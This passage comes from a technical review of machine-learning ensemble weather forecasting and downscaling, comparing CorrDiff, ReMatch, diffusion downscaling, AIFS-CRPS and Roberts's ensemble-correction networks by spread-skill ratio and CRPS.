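- Each training residual is replaced by a weighted average of the calibration residuals paired with it, and the mean estimate is shifted so that the two still add up to the observed field.
- The diffusion model trains on these adjusted examples together with the calibration set.

The adjustment raised the energy of the training residuals from 0.55 to 2.19, about half the 4.29 on new data. Averaging several calibration residuals partly cancels their differences, which probably explains some of the remaining gap. The simple formula now predicts a ratio of 0.71. The table gives results for 600 test cases with 12 samples each.

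| Method | Error of the mean (RMSE) | Spread-skill ratio | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorrDiff | 1.83 | 0.32 | 1.29 |
| Diffusion without a mean predictor | 1.86 | 0.64 | 1.19 |
| ReMatch, same mean predictor as CorrDiff | 1.81 | 0.63 | 1.16 |
| ReMatch, stronger mean predictor | 1.72 | 0.72 | 1.10 |
| CorrDiff conditioned on an uncertainty estimate | 1.86 | 0.87 | 1.15 |

ReMatch almost doubled CorrDiff's ratio and also improved the mean. A diffusion model without a mean predictor (second row) has no residual mismatch, and its ratio was 0.64. ReMatch thus removed about as much under-dispersion as the two-stage design had added. The remaining under-dispersion must have other causes, such as memorisation in the diffusion model or differences between years. The variant conditioned on an uncertainty estimate had the best ratio but a less accurate mean.

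In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues used simulated turbulence and distorted the coarse inputs at four levels. CorrDiff's spread-skill ratio fell as the distortion increased. ReMatch had a better ratio at every level and a more accurate mean at all but the undistorted one. ReMatch's benefit shrank sharply when the calibration set was very small. The method assumes that the calibration data resemble the conditions in which it is used, which is doubtful for a future climate.

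A variance penalty in the second stage would not remove this problem. Tuning its weight on the training residuals would reproduce a spread that is too small. Tuning it on held-out cases could correct the total spread, but a single weight cannot correct a shortfall that varies by place and time. The rainfall GAN also has a fixed mean predictor. Sagna and colleagues kept the version of that predictor with the lowest validation loss, before overfitting became worse, which may have kept the mismatch small.

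### A diffusion model with too much spread

Another way to avoid the mismatch is to use interpolation instead of a trained mean predictor. In *Downscaling weather forecasts from Low- to High-Resolution with Diffusion Models*, Dumont Le Brazidec, Lang and colleagues (2025) interpolate the coarse field to the fine grid and use a diffusion model to generate the difference between the result and the high-resolution field. They chose this because the residuals of a fitted predictor can differ between training and use. Interpolation avoids this problem because it has no fitted weights and so cannot overfit.

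The model was trained on 20,160 pairs of past forecasts, one on a grid of about 100 km and the other on a grid of about 30 km, both started from the same state of the atmosphere. In the test, the model added detail to each of ten coarse forecasts. Measured against weather stations, the detailed forecasts had a better fair CRPS for temperature and wind than the coarse ones. But their spread was larger than that of the physics-based 30 km ensemble the model was meant to imitate.

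Dumont Le Brazidec and colleagues note that the downscaling model learns uncertainty from variation in the training pairs, whereas the physics-based ensemble perturbs its starting conditions and equations. Double counting may add to the difference between the two ensembles. The two forecasts in a training pair drift apart over time, and the model learns this drift as part of the uncertainty, but the ten coarse forecasts used in the test already differ for similar reasons. To limit the drift, the researchers used no training pairs beyond three days.

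This counterexample is weaker than it appears because "too much spread" is relative to another ensemble, which may itself be too narrow compared with observations. Dumont Le Brazidec and colleagues report no spread-skill ratio against the stations.

Their experiments also show that a model can have good average scores and still miss extremes. After training with the moderate noise levels common for photographs, the model produced realistic maps but missed the lowest pressures and strongest winds of Hurricane Idalia. Moderate noise does not fully hide a cyclone, so the model never learned to generate one without traces of it in the input. Further training with much stronger noise brought the distributions for Idalia close to those of the physics-based ensemble, though the peak winds were slightly too weak. This training also improved the results for four other tropical cyclones from August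 2023.

### Global forecasts trained on the CRPS

Sampling losses need neither a critic nor a separate mean predictor. The largest example here is AIFS-CRPS, a global forecasting model that Lang and colleagues trained with the almost fair CRPS as its loss. The model predicts the weather six hours ahead, then uses its own output as the next input. At each step it draws new noise for every point of its internal grid, and this noise changes how the network scales its features.

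During training, two or four copies of the model start from the same state of the atmosphere and receive different noise. The loss compares their forecasts with each other and with the one observed outcome. Later training stages extend the forecasts to as long as three days, so the model also learns how quickly its samples should diverge. Memorisation is unlikely at this scale. The coarser version has 229 million weights, and if the researchers used every six-hourly state from 1979 to 2017, its training outcomes contain nearly 900 numbers per weight. Many of these numbers are closely related, but the ratio is still far higher than for models trained on small tabular datasets.

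AIFS-CRPS produced wind maps without visible blurring even ten days into the forecast, whereas an earlier version of the model, trained on squared error, lost fine detail as the forecast went on. Lang and colleagues found that AIFS-CRPS beat the European Centre's physics-based ensemble for most variables and forecast ranges up to about two weeks. It also did better on forecasts several weeks ahead, but that advantage disappeared once they removed each model's average bias.

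A more accurate mean can improve CRPS even when the spread is far too small, so a better CRPS does not by itself establish correct spread. The spread of the finished forecasts comes from both the learned noise and the differences between starting states. AIFS-CRPS learned its noise from identical starting states, but in use each forecast starts from a slightly different state taken from the physics-based ensemble. The total spread could therefore be correct even if the learned part is wrong. It could also be too large if the learned noise already covers some of the uncertainty about the starting state.

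Because the loss scores each grid point separately, it also cannot detect too little variation over large areas, the problem with the rainfall GAN. The multi-scale loss, which worked on sine waves, is designed to detect such errors.

### Too much spread when samples influence each other

AIFS-CRPS meets the fair CRPS's requirement of independent samples because each copy of the model runs separately. Roberts studied networks that correct errors in a finished ensemble of physics-based forecasts. These networks do not meet the requirement, because an attention mechanism lets each corrected forecast depend on all the others.

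Samples that influence each other can be further apart on average than independent draws from the same distribution. If this increases the expected distance between two samples by $\Delta$, the fair score falls by $\Delta/2$, although the predicted distribution has not improved. The plain score falls by slightly less, $\Delta(M-1)/(2M)$ for $M$ samples. Training therefore rewards the network for pushing the samples apart.

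For the linear correction discussed earlier, the formulas that Roberts derives imply a spread-skill ratio of

$$\sqrt{\frac{M(M+1)}{(M-1)(M-2)}}$$

after training on the fair score. This gives the earlier value of 2.45 for three forecasts and 1.27 for nine, and it approaches 1 as their number grows.

Roberts then tested a real network on weekly average temperatures up to six weeks ahead, training it on forecasts covering 1959 to 2017 and validating it on 2021 to 2023. The ratio was 1.2 when the network trained on nine forecasts at a time. With three, it was 2.8 and training was unstable. Both ratios are close to those from the linear formula, even though the network is far more complicated. In both cases the fair CRPS was better than for the original forecasts, so anyone checking only that score would have judged the network successful.

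Roberts's remedy was to let each forecast exchange information between its own weeks but not with other forecasts. This keeps the samples independent, so the fair score works as intended. The ensemble spread closely matched the error of the ensemble mean, whether the network trained on three or nine forecasts. Most of the improvement over the original forecasts came from correcting average temperature errors. Once these errors were removed, the corrected forecasts were slightly worse than the originals in the first week.

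Roberts also applied the networks trained on ensembles of nine forecasts to ensembles of 100. The design that compares different forecasts had seemed to improve predictions of temperature anomalies (departures from the usual temperature) in weeks two to six with nine forecasts, but with 100 its predictions appeared worse than uncorrected ones. The design that keeps the forecasts separate performed almost the same with both ensemble sizes.
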